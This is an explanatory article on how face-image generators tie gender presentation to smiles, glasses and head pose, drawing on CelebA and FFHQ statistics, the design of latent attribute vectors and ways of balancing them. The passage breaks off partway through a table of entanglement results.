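# How face-image generators tie gender to smiles, glasses and head pose

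## What is a latent space of faces, and what does it mean for gender to be entangled with a smile?

A face-image generator is a neural network that produces photorealistic pictures of faces, usually of people who do not exist. It learns from a large collection of real photographs, including which traits tend to occur together. Related networks compress a photograph and then restore it. With either kind, a user can change one trait of a face, such as by adding glasses, turning the head or removing a smile. Sometimes a second trait changes as well. White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, reported an early case from an online service that added and removed smiles. When the service removed a smile, it also made the face look more masculine.

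Nobody asked for the second change, so it is a side effect of the edit (some papers say "overedit"). It altered the face's gender presentation, meaning how masculine or feminine the face looks to observers. Editing a smile can affect gender presentation because of how the network stores a face.

### How a model turns numbers into a face

Such a model represents each face internally as a list of numbers, called its latent code. The latent space is the set of all possible codes. In many models used for editing, a code typically has 512 numbers, compared with about three million in a colour picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Codes that are close together generally produce faces that look alike. Some models also have an encoder, which finds the code for a given photograph.

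The simplest design is the autoencoder, which *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes as an encoder that compresses a picture into a code and a decoder that rebuilds the picture from the code. Training adjusts both to make the rebuilt picture as close as possible to the original. It doesn't control where the codes end up in the latent space, so a code picked at random usually decodes to something meaningless. This makes the autoencoder a poor tool for generating new faces.

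A variational autoencoder, or VAE, imposes some order on the space. Its encoder assigns each photograph a small cloud of probable codes instead of a single point, and training maximises the quantity

E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)),

where x is the photograph, z a code, q(z|x) the encoder's cloud, p(x|z) the decoder and p(z) a normal distribution centred on zero. The first term rewards accurate rebuilding. The second is a penalty that grows as a cloud drifts away from the normal distribution. It keeps the clouds in one region, and a random code from that region then decodes to a plausible face, if often a slightly blurred one. White's masculinised faces came from a VAE.

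A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of a generator and a discriminator and has no encoder. The generator turns random numbers into a picture, and the discriminator estimates whether a picture is real or generated. Training makes the discriminator better at telling the two apart and the generator better at producing pictures that the discriminator classifies as real. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced StyleGAN, a much-studied GAN for faces. StyleGAN first converts the random code, z, into a second code, w, which controls the picture at every layer of the generator. It therefore has two latent spaces, and a study has to state which one it edits in.

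A flow is a chain of reversible steps that turns a code into a face in one direction and a photograph into its code in the other. Kingma and Dhariwal (2018) trained a flow called *Glow* on celebrity faces and other images. They point out that a flow computes a photograph's code exactly, while a VAE can only approximate it and a GAN has no way to find it. Because the steps are reversible, the code must hold as many numbers as the picture.

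Diffusion models make pictures out of noise. *Generative Models* (Lu, 2026) calls them the driving force behind today's leading systems. In training, a program mixes a known amount of random noise into a real photograph and adjusts the network until it can predict that noise. To produce a new face, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at a time.

Whether a diffusion model has an encoder depends on what counts as an encoder. The path from photograph to noise is a fixed procedure with no learned parts. Preechakul, Chatthee and colleagues (2021), in *Diffusion Autoencoders*, point out that one variant can run its generation backwards to get a particular noise picture, then recover the photograph from it very accurately. But that noise picture contains little that a viewer would recognise as a property of the face, and points between two such pictures do not decode to a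 blend of the two people. Their own design adds a learned encoder, which produces 512 numbers that do describe such properties. *Controlled Face Manipulation and Synthesis for Data Augmentation* (2026) still uses this code to edit faces, controlling facial expressions with straight-line movements in it.

### Reconstruction, inversion and edits

Encoding a photograph and decoding it again without changes gives a reconstruction, which is rarely perfect except in flow models. Comparing an edited image with the reconstruction, rather than with the original photograph, separates the effect of the edit from the losses of encoding.

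A GAN needs a detour before it can do anything with a real photograph. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *GAN Inversion*, define inversion as the search for the code whose generated picture comes closest to the photograph:

z* = arg min ℓ(G(z), x),

where G is the generator, x the photograph and ℓ a measure of how different two pictures are. A program can carry out this search separately for each photograph. It can also train an extra encoder to guess the code, or start from such a guess and refine it.

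Once a face has a code, an edit comes down to an addition. An attribute vector is a direction in latent space along which one visible trait grows stronger or weaker. For his smile vector White took the average code of smiling faces and subtracted the average code of unsmiling ones. With v as the vector, the edited code is

z_edited = z + αv.

A positive α adds a smile, a negative α removes one, and a larger magnitude makes the change stronger. *InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020) finds the direction differently, by fitting a flat boundary between the codes of faces with a trait and those without it, then moving at right angles to that boundary. With newer text-guided editors, the user types an instruction such as "add glasses" instead of handling a vector, but the question of what else changes in the face remains.

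### Correlation in photographs and entanglement in a model

A coupling is a statistical link between gender presentation and another trait, either in a dataset or in a model's output. Two traits a and b are not linked if P(a and b) = P(a) × P(b), which means that knowing one doesn't help in guessing the other. Anyone can check this in a labelled dataset by counting how often the two labels occur separately and together.

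A representation is entangled when changing one trait in it also changes another. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, distinguish this from correlation using the example of foot length and body height. Tall people tend to have long feet, so the two traits correlate in pictures of people, but anyone can imagine a person's feet growing while their height stays the same. A model that has seen only the pictures may store both traits as a single number for size, and then it cannot lengthen the feet without also changing the height.

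Researchers use different standards for calling a representation disentangled. Träuble and colleagues require that each trait move exactly one number of the code and that no two traits share a number. (Formally, the Jacobian of the map from traits to code, a table of how fast each number changes with each trait, must be diagonal up to reordering.) Shen and colleagues use a weaker standard, under which two traits are disentangled if their attribute vectors are perpendicular. Their rough measure of entanglement is the product n₁ᵀn₂ of the two unit vectors, which is zero for perpendicular directions and one for identical directions. A smile spread over all 512 numbers of a code could meet the weaker standard and still fail the stricter one.

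Under either standard, a correlation in the data does not by itself show that a model is entangled, nor do uncorrelated data guarantee that it is disentangled. Träuble and colleagues cite an earlier theorem showing that, without labels or some other added assumption, training a model to match its data cannot single out a disentangled code, because entangled codes can fit the data just as well.

The mix of faces a generator produces also doesn't directly show whether traits are entangled. A generator might produce more smiling women than smiling men only because it draws the codes for smiling women more often, even though moving along its smile direction leaves gender presentation unchanged. If an edit to one trait does change another, the cause may be a badly chosen direction through an otherwise well-ordered space. Shen and colleagues therefore separately measure how strongly two traits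 correlate in the real photographs, how strongly they correlate in generated faces, and the angle between their attribute vectors.

### Three different faults called bias

Papers on face generation use "bias" to mean a skewed mix of faces, a latent direction that also changes a second trait, or unequal quality between groups.

A set of generated faces is skewed when some kinds of face appear too often, for instance if nearly everyone with glasses is a man. Researchers detect this by generating many faces and counting how many are of each kind. If the training photographs were already skewed, researchers compare the rate in the photographs with the rate in the generated faces. The difference is called the bias shift, and a shift that enlarges the existing skew is called amplification.

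White's smile vector had another fault: it changed gender presentation along with the smile. Finding this kind of fault requires editing faces and checking what else changed. Text-guided editors have a similar fault, the stereotyped edit. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) describes earlier work that used editors to make a woman look like a chief executive and checked whether the result looked like a man. According to the paper, such work had not yet examined demographic bias in simple appearance changes, such as adding a hat or changing hair colour.

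Unequal quality means a system works better for one group than another. Many well-known studies of this fault look at programs that detect or recognise faces. A face generator has the same fault if, for example, removing glasses fails more often, or damages the rest of the picture more, in photographs of one gender than of the other.

A model can have any of these faults without the others. For example, a model that generates equal numbers of women and men can still have a smile vector that makes faces more masculine, and that vector may work equally smoothly on everybody.

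### The photographs and their gender labels

Three collections of photographs recur in this research. *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014) introduced CelebA, which holds 202,599 pictures of about 10,000 celebrities, with 40 yes-or-no labels per picture, such as Smiling, Eyeglasses and Male. *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (2017) introduced CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution version of 30,000 of these pictures. Flickr-Faces-HQ, or FFHQ, contains 70,000 faces from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Karras and colleagues collected it for StyleGAN and acknowledge that it inherits "all the biases of that website".

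A gender label is the binary male or female tag that an annotator or a classifier gives a picture. Little is known about how CelebA's pictures were tagged. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, found only the statement that "a professional labeling company" did the work. *Fairness GAN* (2018) quotes a somewhat fuller description, which says the labelers were 50 paid men and women aged 20 to 30 from mainland China.

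People largely agree on the Male label. When two annotators working for Wu and colleagues independently labelled 1,000 CelebA pictures, they differed on Male in 23 cases, on eyeglasses in 3 and on smiling in 141. This agreement shows that viewers share a convention for reading faces, but it is not evidence about the person in the picture. In *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, Park and He (2026) therefore treat the label as a perceived category and state that findings based on it do not address gender identity, non-binary identity or biological sex.

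Other datasets are worded to show this limit. *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (2021) replaces "female" and "male" with "predominantly feminine" and "predominantly masculine". It has no non-binary category, on the grounds that nobody can label gender identity from an image. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), which labels people in a large collection of web images, also uses only two perceived genders and warns that systems relying on such labels can misgender people.

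Generated faces have no human labels, so researchers usually label them with a classifier. Shen and colleagues trained one on CelebA's labels and applied it to 500,000 synthetic faces. CelebA's 40 labels don't include head pose, so they computed it from the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth. To find the direction for each trait, they sampled from the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest. Faces that the classifier scored as neither clearly male nor clearly female were therefore not used to find the gender direction.

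When a study reports that a smile edit "changes gender", it means that an observer or a classifier would be more likely to give the edited face the other gender tag. But a classifier trained on CelebA photographs, in which women smile more often than men, may count a missing smile itself as a sign of masculinity.

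## Why are gender, smiling, glasses and head pose linked in face photographs?

White's service made faces look more masculine when it removed a smile, so he looked for the cause in CelebA, his model's training data. He sorted its pictures by two labels, Smiling and Male. In the table, "men" and "women" mean pictures with and without the Male label.

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 17% | 31% | 48% |
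| Not smiling | 25% | 27% | 52% |
| Total | 42% | 58% | 100% |

About 40% of the men (17/42) and 53% of the women (31/58) are smiling. White's text gives these rates as 42% and 58%, but those are the shares of men and women in the collection (the column totals).

Later counts match the table, not the text. In *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of steering image models, the counts for the three parts of CelebA add up to 97,669 smiling faces, or 48.2% of all pictures. The text's smiling rates of 42% and 58% would give 51%. *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (2019), using a face collection with CelebA's attribute labels, reports that women make up 65% of the smiling faces, as the table also implies (31/48).

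The correlation between the Male and Smiling labels follows from the four cells:

φ = (0.17 × 0.27 − 0.31 × 0.25) / √(0.42 × 0.58 × 0.48 × 0.52) ≈ −0.13.

This correlation is weak on a scale from −1 to 1. Its square is below 0.02, so gender accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the smiling label. Women are even a slight majority of the unsmiling faces (27 of every 52). Still, a smile vector computed from these pictures contains some information about gender.

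### Glasses, age and head pose

Glasses are much rarer in CelebA than smiles, and far more skewed by gender. According to *SwordBench*, 6.5% of the training pictures show eyeglasses, and 79.42% of those carry the Male label. Using White's totals, about 12% of the men and 2% of the women wear glasses, which gives a correlation with Male of about 0.20. *Attention IoU* (2025), a study of which parts of a picture CelebA classifiers rely on, gives 0.26 ± 0.02. The margin suggests that this figure comes from the predictions of several trained classifiers, not from the labels.

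A correlation understates how unevenly a rare trait is split between men and women. If every person with glasses in CelebA were a man, the correlation between glasses and gender would be only 0.31. Nearly all necktie wearers are men, yet Park and He report a correlation of just 0.33. The next table therefore gives both the correlations and the shares of women. The share for neckties comes from *SwordBench*, and the other shares come from *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization*. Park and He calculated the correlations for neckties, make-up and lipstick.

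| Trait | Women among faces with the trait | Correlation with Male |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 65% | −0.13 |
| Eyeglasses | 21% | 0.20 |
| Necktie | 0.2% | 0.33 |
| Heavy make-up | almost 100% | −0.67 |
| Lipstick | 99% | −0.79 |

Age could explain part of the link between glasses and men. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) reports that women make up 39.5% of the CelebA faces labelled old, and men 31.6% of those labelled young. The men in CelebA are therefore older on average, and older people wear glasses more often. Shen and colleagues found that gender, age and eyeglasses correlate strongly with one another in CelebA-HQ.

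But CelebA's age label cannot explain the whole gap. If wearing glasses depended only on whether a face was labelled young or old, men would make up between 31.6% of glasses wearers (their share of the young faces) and 60.5% (their share of the old faces). They actually make up 79%. Because the label has only two values, age differences within the old group might explain some of the remainder. Counting glasses among men and women of the same age would show how much.

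There is less evidence on head pose. Shen and colleagues found that the direction a face turns, left or right, is almost uncorrelated with gender, smiling, age and glasses in CelebA-HQ. However, they scored pose on a scale from left to right. If one gender tended to turn further from the camera, but equally often in both directions, the left and right turns would cancel out and the correlation would still be close to zero.

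Women may also tilt their heads sideways more than men do. Selfiecity, a project that analysed 3,200 Instagram selfies from five cities, measured an average tilt of 12.3° for women and 8.2° for men. This difference may be missing from a face model's training data, because Karras and colleagues automatically aligned the Flickr faces in FFHQ, and alignment usually rotates a picture until the eyes are level.

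FFHQ now has labels that would allow a direct count. *Generative Adversarial Registration for Improved Conditional Deformable Templates* (2021) describes FFHQ-Aging, which has labels for gender, ten age groups, type of glasses and all three angles of head pose.

### How people behave in front of a camera

White called the link between gender and smiling unexpected and attributed it to sampling bias. Psychologists had already found the same link outside photo collections. *The Contingent Smile* (2003), a meta-analysis by the psychologist Marianne LaFrance and colleagues, combined 448 measurements from 162 research reports. Women and adolescent girls smiled more than men and adolescent boys, but the averages were only 0.41 standard deviations apart (d = 0.41), so the groups overlapped heavily.

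This result can be roughly compared with CelebA by expressing both as odds ratios. In CelebA, the odds of smiling are 31 to 27 for women and 17 to 25 for men, which gives an odds ratio of 1.69. The effect size d of 0.41 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2.1, using the standard approximation ln(odds ratio) = πd/√3.

*A large-scale analysis of sex differences in facial expressions* (McDuff, Kodra and colleagues, 2017) measured smiling in people who were not posing. It recorded 1,862 people through their own webcams while they watched advertisements. Software detected smiles in 26.0% of the women's videos and 19.7% of the men's, an odds ratio of 1.43. The gap was statistically significant in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not in France or China. The software's agreement with human coders differed somewhat between men and women, which could have affected the size of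 the gap.

CelebA's ratio lies between these two. The studies measured smiles differently, so the comparison is only approximate, but CelebA could have a gap of this size even without a skewed choice of pictures.

However, the gap varied with culture and age in *The Contingent Smile*, and it grew when the situation made people more conscious of gender-appropriate behaviour. Fischer and LaFrance likewise conclude in *What Drives the Smile and the Tear* that its size depends on gender-specific norms and on the social and emotional context.

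Norms for photographs have also changed. *A Century of Portraits* (Ginosar, Rakelly and colleagues, 2015) measured the curve of the lips in 37,921 front-facing portraits from American high school yearbooks of 1905 to 2013. Smiles grew rapidly from the 1900s to the 1950s, dipped in the 1960s and grew again. Women smiled more than men throughout. The paper cites the historian Kotchemidova, who describes how nineteenth-century sitters kept a serious face and said "prunes" to make the mouth look small. She suggests that Kodak's advertising later taught the public to smile for snapshots.

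Yearbooks are useful evidence because every student sat for the same kind of portrait. Celebrity status and press photographers' choices therefore cannot explain a gap that also appears in yearbooks.

Men wear glasses more often than women in CelebA, but American women are more likely than American men to wear them. YouGov's *Why most Americans prefer glasses over contact lenses* reports that 49% of women and 46% of men wear only glasses, while 14% of women and 10% of men wear both glasses and contact lenses. Among Americans aged 12 to 17, 48.2% of girls and 35.3% of boys wore glasses or contact lenses in 2019, according to Reuben and Elgaddal in *QuickStats*. These figures cover one country and leave out sunglasses, but they make it unlikely that CelebA's men wear more glasses just because more men need them.

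Women wear glasses more often than men in daily life but less often in published photographs, and not only among celebrities. *A Replication Study* (2019), which deals with the contested question of whether software can predict sexual orientation from faces, found eyewear in the dating-profile photographs of 20% of straight men and 4% of straight women. That is about the same five-to-one ratio as in CelebA, among people who mostly chose their own pictures. Women may take their glasses off for the camera, switch to contact lenses or choose a different photograph, but the counts do not show which.

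### Which people and pictures enter a collection

CelebA contains people famous enough to appear in online media. About 58% of its pictures show women and about 77% show people labelled young, according to *Illumination and Shadows in Head Rotation* (2023). Famous women tend to be younger than famous men. Park and He cite research on films that found the major male characters were mostly in their thirties and forties, and the major female characters in their twenties and thirties. A collection drawn from such media will contain older men and younger women, so traits that come with age, such as grey hair, will be associated with men. In CelebA, men make up 85% of the people with grey hair.

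The links between these traits can depend on which pictures a dataset includes. In *Covering up bias in CelebA-like datasets with Markov blankets*, Prabhu, Yap and colleagues (2019) argue that CelebA-HQ inherits CelebA's biases because its makers picked its pictures from CelebA. Shen and colleagues' results for glasses and gender fit this argument. But they found no correlation between smiling and gender in CelebA-HQ, although the two were linked in FFHQ.

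Shen and colleagues scored both collections with the same classifier, trained on CelebA, so differences between two teams of annotators cannot explain the contrast. The classifier might still perform differently on Flickr pictures. CelebA's correlation of −0.13 is also so weak that a small change in the selection of photographs could remove it, or a researcher might describe it as no correlation.

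Karras and colleagues built FFHQ from Flickr pictures with permissive licences. They filtered the pictures automatically and paid online workers to remove statues, paintings and photographs of photographs. They report far more variety in age, ethnicity and image background than in CelebA-HQ, and much better coverage of glasses and hats. This variety could strengthen or weaken a link between gender and smiling, because a link across a whole collection can differ from the links within the groups it contains.

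Selfiecity's figures illustrate how combining photographs from different cities can link smiling with men, even if women and men within each city smile equally. Its Moscow selfies showed 4.6 women for every man and had an average smile score of 0.53. In Bangkok, there were 1.3 women for every man and the average was 0.68. If women and men smiled equally within each city, pooling the project's 640 selfies from each would still give women an average of 0.59 and men 0.64, because a larger share of the women than of the men would come from Moscow, where the average score was lower.

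The links found in CelebA and FFHQ may not hold in the web-scale collections of captioned pictures that text-to-image models learn from. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* supplies labels of perceived gender for one of these collections, but repeating White's count on it would also require labels for smiles.

### How annotators label the pictures

Labelling errors can weaken a link as well as create one. If annotators make mistakes about smiles equally often for women and men, the mistakes blur the difference between the groups. For a trait that about half the faces have, with the same error rate e in both directions, the recorded correlation is

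φ_recorded = (1 − 2e) × φ_true.

Wu and colleagues' two annotators disagreed about smiling in 14.1% of pictures. If they made errors independently and at the same rate, each mislabeled about 7.6% of the pictures. At that error rate, CelebA's correlation of −0.13 would correspond to a true correlation of about −0.15.

CelebA's own smile labels may be more consistent than that. Wu and colleagues found 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces in the collection. The smile labels differed in only 196 pairs, the eyeglasses labels in 10 and the Male labels in 12. They also checked the labels of 12 traits on which people agree well, which did not include smiling. The label was wrong for 3% of the pictures labelled as showing eyeglasses and 4.2% of those labelled Male. Errors this rare cannot produce a five-to-one difference in glasses.

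Other labels are much less reliable. *MAAD-Face* (2020) estimated that CelebA's labels are about 85% accurate overall, but warned that such results are indicators rather than exact values. Wu and colleagues' annotators agreed on high cheekbones only about as often as two people guessing at random. In CelebA, though, this label is fairly consistent across duplicates, and Park and He found that it correlates strongly with smiling (0.68). A smile lifts the cheeks, so CelebA's annotators may have been responding partly to the smile when they judged cheekbones, which would link the two labels unintentionally.

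White ran into this problem with the label Blurry. His model produced soft-looking faces, and he tried to sharpen them by moving their codes away from a blur vector computed from the label. This made the faces sharper but also brighter. White concluded that annotators had been more likely to call dark pictures blurry. CelebA has no brightness label, so he could not correct the imbalance by counting labels. Instead, he used a filter to blur copies of a large set of training pictures, encoded both versions and subtracted one average code from the other. The copies differed from the originals only in blur, and the new vector sharpened faces without brightening them.

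The later audit by Wu and colleagues supports White's distrust of the Blurry label. Across duplicate faces, Blurry was the most inconsistent of all 40 labels, scoring 0.53 on a scale where 1 means random labelling. Wu and colleagues point out that copies of one photograph can differ in compression, so some disagreements may reflect real differences in sharpness. Another possible explanation, besides White's, is that dark photographs really are blurrier on average, because cameras need longer exposures in dim light and movement during a long exposure blurs the picture. White's synthetic vector avoids the side effect in either case.

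### Dress and make-up

In CelebA, gender is most strongly linked to things people wear. Women account for 99% of the faces with lipstick and 96% of those with earrings, and men for 99.8% of those with neckties. These customs are old. In the yearbooks that Ginosar and colleagues studied, suits remained the default dress for men throughout the twentieth century, while women's hairstyles and glasses changed from decade to decade.

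Part of the link between lipstick and gender in CelebA comes from the labelling itself. Annotators saw only a photograph, and people judge gender in photographs partly by make-up, hair and clothing. An annotator who sees lipstick is less likely to apply the Male label, which strengthens the recorded correlation. Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, add that celebrity pictures show only "a very narrow range of gender expression". People whose appearance would weaken the links, such as men with visible make-up, are rare in the collection.

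Dress and make-up also link traits that correlate only weakly with each other. Park and He grouped CelebA's labels by how strongly they correlate. One group includes smiling, lipstick, heavy make-up, earrings and youth, and another includes eyeglasses, Male, neckties, grey hair and a receding hairline. Labels in the same group can still be almost unrelated, as smiling and youth are. In the eyeglasses group, neckties correlate only weakly with facial hair (0.06 to 0.10).

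A standard way to look behind such groupings is to ask which traits remain linked after accounting for all the others. Prabhu and colleagues did this for CelebA-HQ with an Ising model, a network originally from physics in which every node is either on or off. The model estimates the probability of each label from the rest:

P(aⱼ = 1 | all other labels) = 1 / (1 + exp(−τⱼ − Σ βⱼₖaₖ)).

Here aₖ is 1 if a face has trait k and 0 if not, τⱼ reflects how common trait j is, and βⱼₖ measures the link between j and k with the other labels held fixed. Two traits that occur together only because both accompany a third should have a β near zero. The method can only account for labelled traits, so it cannot reveal, for example, that a photographer asked women to smile.

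### Should a model reproduce these links?

White separated correlations that follow from the facts, such as that between lipstick and heavy make-up, from correlations due to sampling. The evidence supports only part of his classification. He attributed the link between smiling and gender to sampling, but the yearbooks and webcam recordings show a similar difference between men and women. The surplus of glasses on men does not match who wears glasses in the United States, but it recurs in dating profiles, so it appears to reflect how people look in photographs rather than their eyesight. Whether smiling is linked to gender in a particular dataset does depend on which pictures it includes, since the link is present in FFHQ but not in CelebA-HQ.

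An image editor may need to separate two traits even when the link between them is real. In CelebA, 36% of the faces smile with an open mouth, 12% smile with a closed mouth, 12% have an open mouth without a smile, and 40% have neither. The correlation between smiling and an open mouth is about 0.52, four times as strong as that between smiling and gender, and it has an obvious physical cause. White nevertheless computed separate directions for the two traits so that a user could add a closed-mouth smile. An editor that cannot produce such a smile is less useful, even if its results closely match the average photograph.

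The argument for separation is stronger for gender presentation, because its link with smiling is much weaker and a user who removes a smile has not asked for a different-looking person. A difference between group averages does not justify altering an individual face.

Some uses call for reproducing a link. A model meant to generate typical American yearbook portraits of the 1950s would misrepresent them if it made boys and girls smile equally. Ginosar and colleagues study such patterns as historical evidence, so their work depends on keeping them. But a general-purpose generator has no single set of photographs to match, since a model that matched the smiles in CelebA-HQ would not match those in FFHQ.

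Reproducing a link can also have social effects that accuracy does not measure. Denton and colleagues used a face generator to test a smile classifier, but chose not to edit pictures along the Male direction. They argue that such an edit would change several traits that viewers read as signs of gender, and that showing the results could reinforce the idea that women and men should look a certain way. They recommend editing only observable features of the face. Editing a smile or a pair of glasses this way still requires a direction that does not also change apparent gender.

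## How does a link in the data become a side effect in the model?

In CelebA, gender accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the smiling label, yet White's smile edits visibly changed how masculine a face looked. The problem was how he had computed the smile vector, and he fixed it without retraining the model. Some side effects are harder to fix because the model itself has stored two traits as one.

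### White's smile vector and its repair

White used a VAE that another team had trained on CelebA. His online service, an automated Twitter account, edited pictures with his smile vector, which is the average code of smiling faces minus that of unsmiling ones. He compared the edited faces with their unedited reconstructions, so losses from encoding cannot explain why faces looked more masculine after a smile was removed.

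To repair the vector, White repeated some of the training examples until smiling was equally common among men and women, then computed the two averages again. In his example faces, the new vector removed smiles without making the faces look more masculine, but he did not measure how far either vector shifted gender presentation.

White scored a face for an attribute by taking the dot product of the face's code and the attribute's vector. In the VAE, the smile score classified 87% of photographs correctly and the Male score 81%. White used the scores only to classify photographs, but comparing a face's Male score before and after a smile edit would show the size of the side effect.

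### How the average picks up gender

Suppose that a face's code is roughly a sum of separate effects:

z = μ + s·a + g·b + ε.

Here s is 1 for a smiling face and 0 otherwise, and g is 1 for a face with the Male label and 0 otherwise. The vector a is the effect of a smile on the code, b is the effect of looking male, μ is a constant and ε stands for everything else. If ε averages out, the mean code of the smiling faces is μ + a + P(male | smiling)·b, and that of the unsmiling faces is μ + P(male | not smiling)·b. Subtracting one from the other gives the smile vector:

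v = a + [P(male | smiling) − P(male | not smiling)]·b.

With the counts in White's table, the bracketed term is 17/48 − 25/52 ≈ −0.13. The smile vector therefore contains a full smile and about an eighth of the step from male to female. Subtracting the vector to remove a smile also moves the face the same distance toward male.

An editor who wants a stronger change multiplies the whole vector, including the unwanted part. At strength 3, the edit moves a face's code towards the male average by about 38% of the distance between the average female and male codes (for faces with the same expression). This would take a woman's code past the midpoint between the two averages only if it started more than about 12% of the way towards the male average.

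The same formula predicts a larger side effect for glasses. Men make up 79% of the CelebA faces with glasses and about 39% of those without, so the bracket is 0.40, three times as large as for smiling. The correlation of glasses with gender (0.20) is only slightly stronger than that of smiling (−0.13). The difference arises because glasses are rare:

P(male | trait) − P(male | no trait) = φ × √[p_male(1 − p_male) / (p_trait(1 − p_trait))],

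where φ is the correlation and each p is the share of all faces with that label. For a given correlation, a rarer trait produces a larger side effect. For turning the head left or right, which is almost uncorrelated with gender, the formula predicts hardly any.

Balancing the groups sets the bracket to zero. For example, White's four groups become equal in size if each smiling man counts 1.82 times, each unsmiling man 1.24 times and each unsmiling woman 1.15 times. Men then make up half of the smiling faces and half of the unsmiling ones, and v = a. Balancing also corrects the gender vector. Without it, that vector contains about 13% of a smile, so using it to make a face more masculine would also make the face smile a little less.

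### Where the derivation fails

The derivation assumes that a smile changes the code the same way for everyone. Without that assumption, the balanced vector is still the average of two differences, one between smiling and unsmiling men and one between smiling and unsmiling women. If the two are unequal, the average fits neither group exactly.

It also assumes that smiling and unsmiling faces are alike in all other traits. Each trait that differs adds its own term to the vector, and balancing on the Male label leaves some of these terms in place. Suppose that 60% of smiling women and 50% of unsmiling women had professionally styled hair, which CelebA does not label, and that no men did. The balanced smile vector would still contain 5% of the effect of styled hair, which a viewer might read as a change in femininity. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations*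 (2026) gives a theory of such cases, in which unlabelled varieties within one label are linked to other traits.

Balancing even the labelled traits soon becomes impractical, because CelebA's 40 labels allow about a trillion combinations and it has only 202,599 pictures. *ICON decomposition* (2026) points out that methods that estimate one trait at a time cannot separate that trait's contribution from the contributions of traits that occur with it. *ConceptBasis* (2026) estimates the directions for all labelled traits in a single regression, holding the other labels fixed as it estimates each one. This avoids counting combinations, but it requires the effects to be additive and cannot correct for unlabelled traits.

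Mislabelled smiles do less harm. If annotators make errors equally often for men and women, the smile part and the gender part of the vector shrink by the same factor, so the vector gets shorter but keeps its direction.

Finally, equal distances in the latent space do not always produce equally visible changes in the decoded face. Moving a code 0.38 of the way towards the male average may make a face look much more masculine or hardly different. The formula explains why a side effect occurs and in which direction, but how strong it looks has to be judged from the decoded pictures.

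A direction found with a classifier can still have this problem. *Probing the Probes* (2025) trained linear classifiers on equal numbers of examples with and without a trait. The resulting directions often classified accurately but relied heavily on features that merely accompany the trait. Balancing smiling and unsmiling faces in this way would still leave more women among the smiling ones.

### Telling a faulty direction from a merged representation

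White's repair changed only the vector, which shows that the fault was there and not in the network. The network must already have contained a way to remove a smile without making the face more masculine. No such direction exists in a model that has merged the two traits. If a single number in the code ran from "unsmiling man" to "smiling woman", any edit that added a smile would also make the face more feminine, however the averages were weighted.

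A more recent model had the same kind of fault as White's. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) computed directions for CelebA's labels in a diffusion autoencoder, fitting each direction by least squares. For a yes-or-no label, this gives exactly half of White's difference of averages. Moving a face along the necktie direction added a tie, but also a moustache and glasses. The formula predicts a large gender component in the necktie direction because men make up 99.8% of the faces with neckties and less than 42% of the rest, which puts the bracket above 0.57.

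Erogullari and colleagues then adjusted the directions to be nearly perpendicular to each other. In the same autoencoder, the adjusted necktie direction added the tie and changed the rest of the face much less. The evidence is only a few example pictures, but it again suggests that the problem was a faulty direction and not a merged representation.

### Why training may leave traits merged

Training minimises the average loss over all training pictures. Grouped by smiling and gender, that average is

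average loss = Σ P(s, g) × L(s, g),

where L(s, g) is the mean loss for faces with that combination of traits. If the data contain no smiling men, their term has a weight of zero, and it makes no difference how the model would draw one. A model with a single number for both traits then fits as well as a model with two. In a VAE, the single number is even cheaper, because the penalty term charges for all the information in the code and a second number would only repeat the first.

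CelebA is far from this extreme. About 34,000 of its pictures show smiling men, so a VAE that drew every smiling person as a woman would do badly on a sixth of its training data.

Träuble and colleagues prove that there is some pressure towards entanglement even when every combination of traits occurs in the data. A VAE draws the numbers in a random code independently. In CelebA, 48% of faces are smiling and 42% are men. If one number controlled only the smile and another only gender, 0.48 × 0.42 ≈ 20% of the generated faces would be smiling men, compared with 17% in CelebA. More generally, if traits are correlated in the data, a model with independent numbers can match the data perfectly only if its code is entangled.

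In the proof, the loss of fit equals the mismatch between how often the combinations of traits occur in the data and in the model. For smiling and gender in CelebA, the mismatch is about 0.012 bits per picture, a tiny part of the information in a photograph. It would be a full bit for two evenly split traits that always occurred together. The proof covers traits that vary smoothly, so applying it to yes-or-no labels is only an illustration. The illustration suggests that a link as weak as the one between smiling and gender puts little pressure on a VAE to merge them.

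### Models trained on correlated traits

Träuble and colleagues tested the effect on 4,260 models. They used three collections of artificial pictures of simple objects, in which every trait is known, and made pairs of traits correlate by choosing which pictures to include. In one collection, for instance, larger objects tended to appear at larger viewing angles. With both traits on a scale from 0 to 1, they drew combinations according to

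p(c₁, c₂) ∝ exp(−(c₁ − c₂)² / 2σ²),

so a smaller σ means a stronger correlation. Of the models, 2,880 learned from the pictures alone. They belonged to six types of VAE designed to separate traits, each trained with six settings and five random starts. The remaining 1,380 tested a remedy.

To measure entanglement, the team trained decision trees to predict each trait from the code's ten numbers and recorded how much each number contributed. They then ignored contributions below a threshold, which they raised step by step. The entanglement score of two traits is the highest threshold at which shared numbers still connect them. The table gives the average scores for object size and viewing angle. It also converts σ into an approximate correlation, assuming that both traits vary continuously, and includes a pair of CelebA traits whose correlation is similar, ignoring sign.

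| σ | Approximate correlation | Score for size and angle | Median score of other pairs | Similar pair in CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.09 | Lipstick and gender (0.79) |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.09 | Necktie and gender (0.33) |
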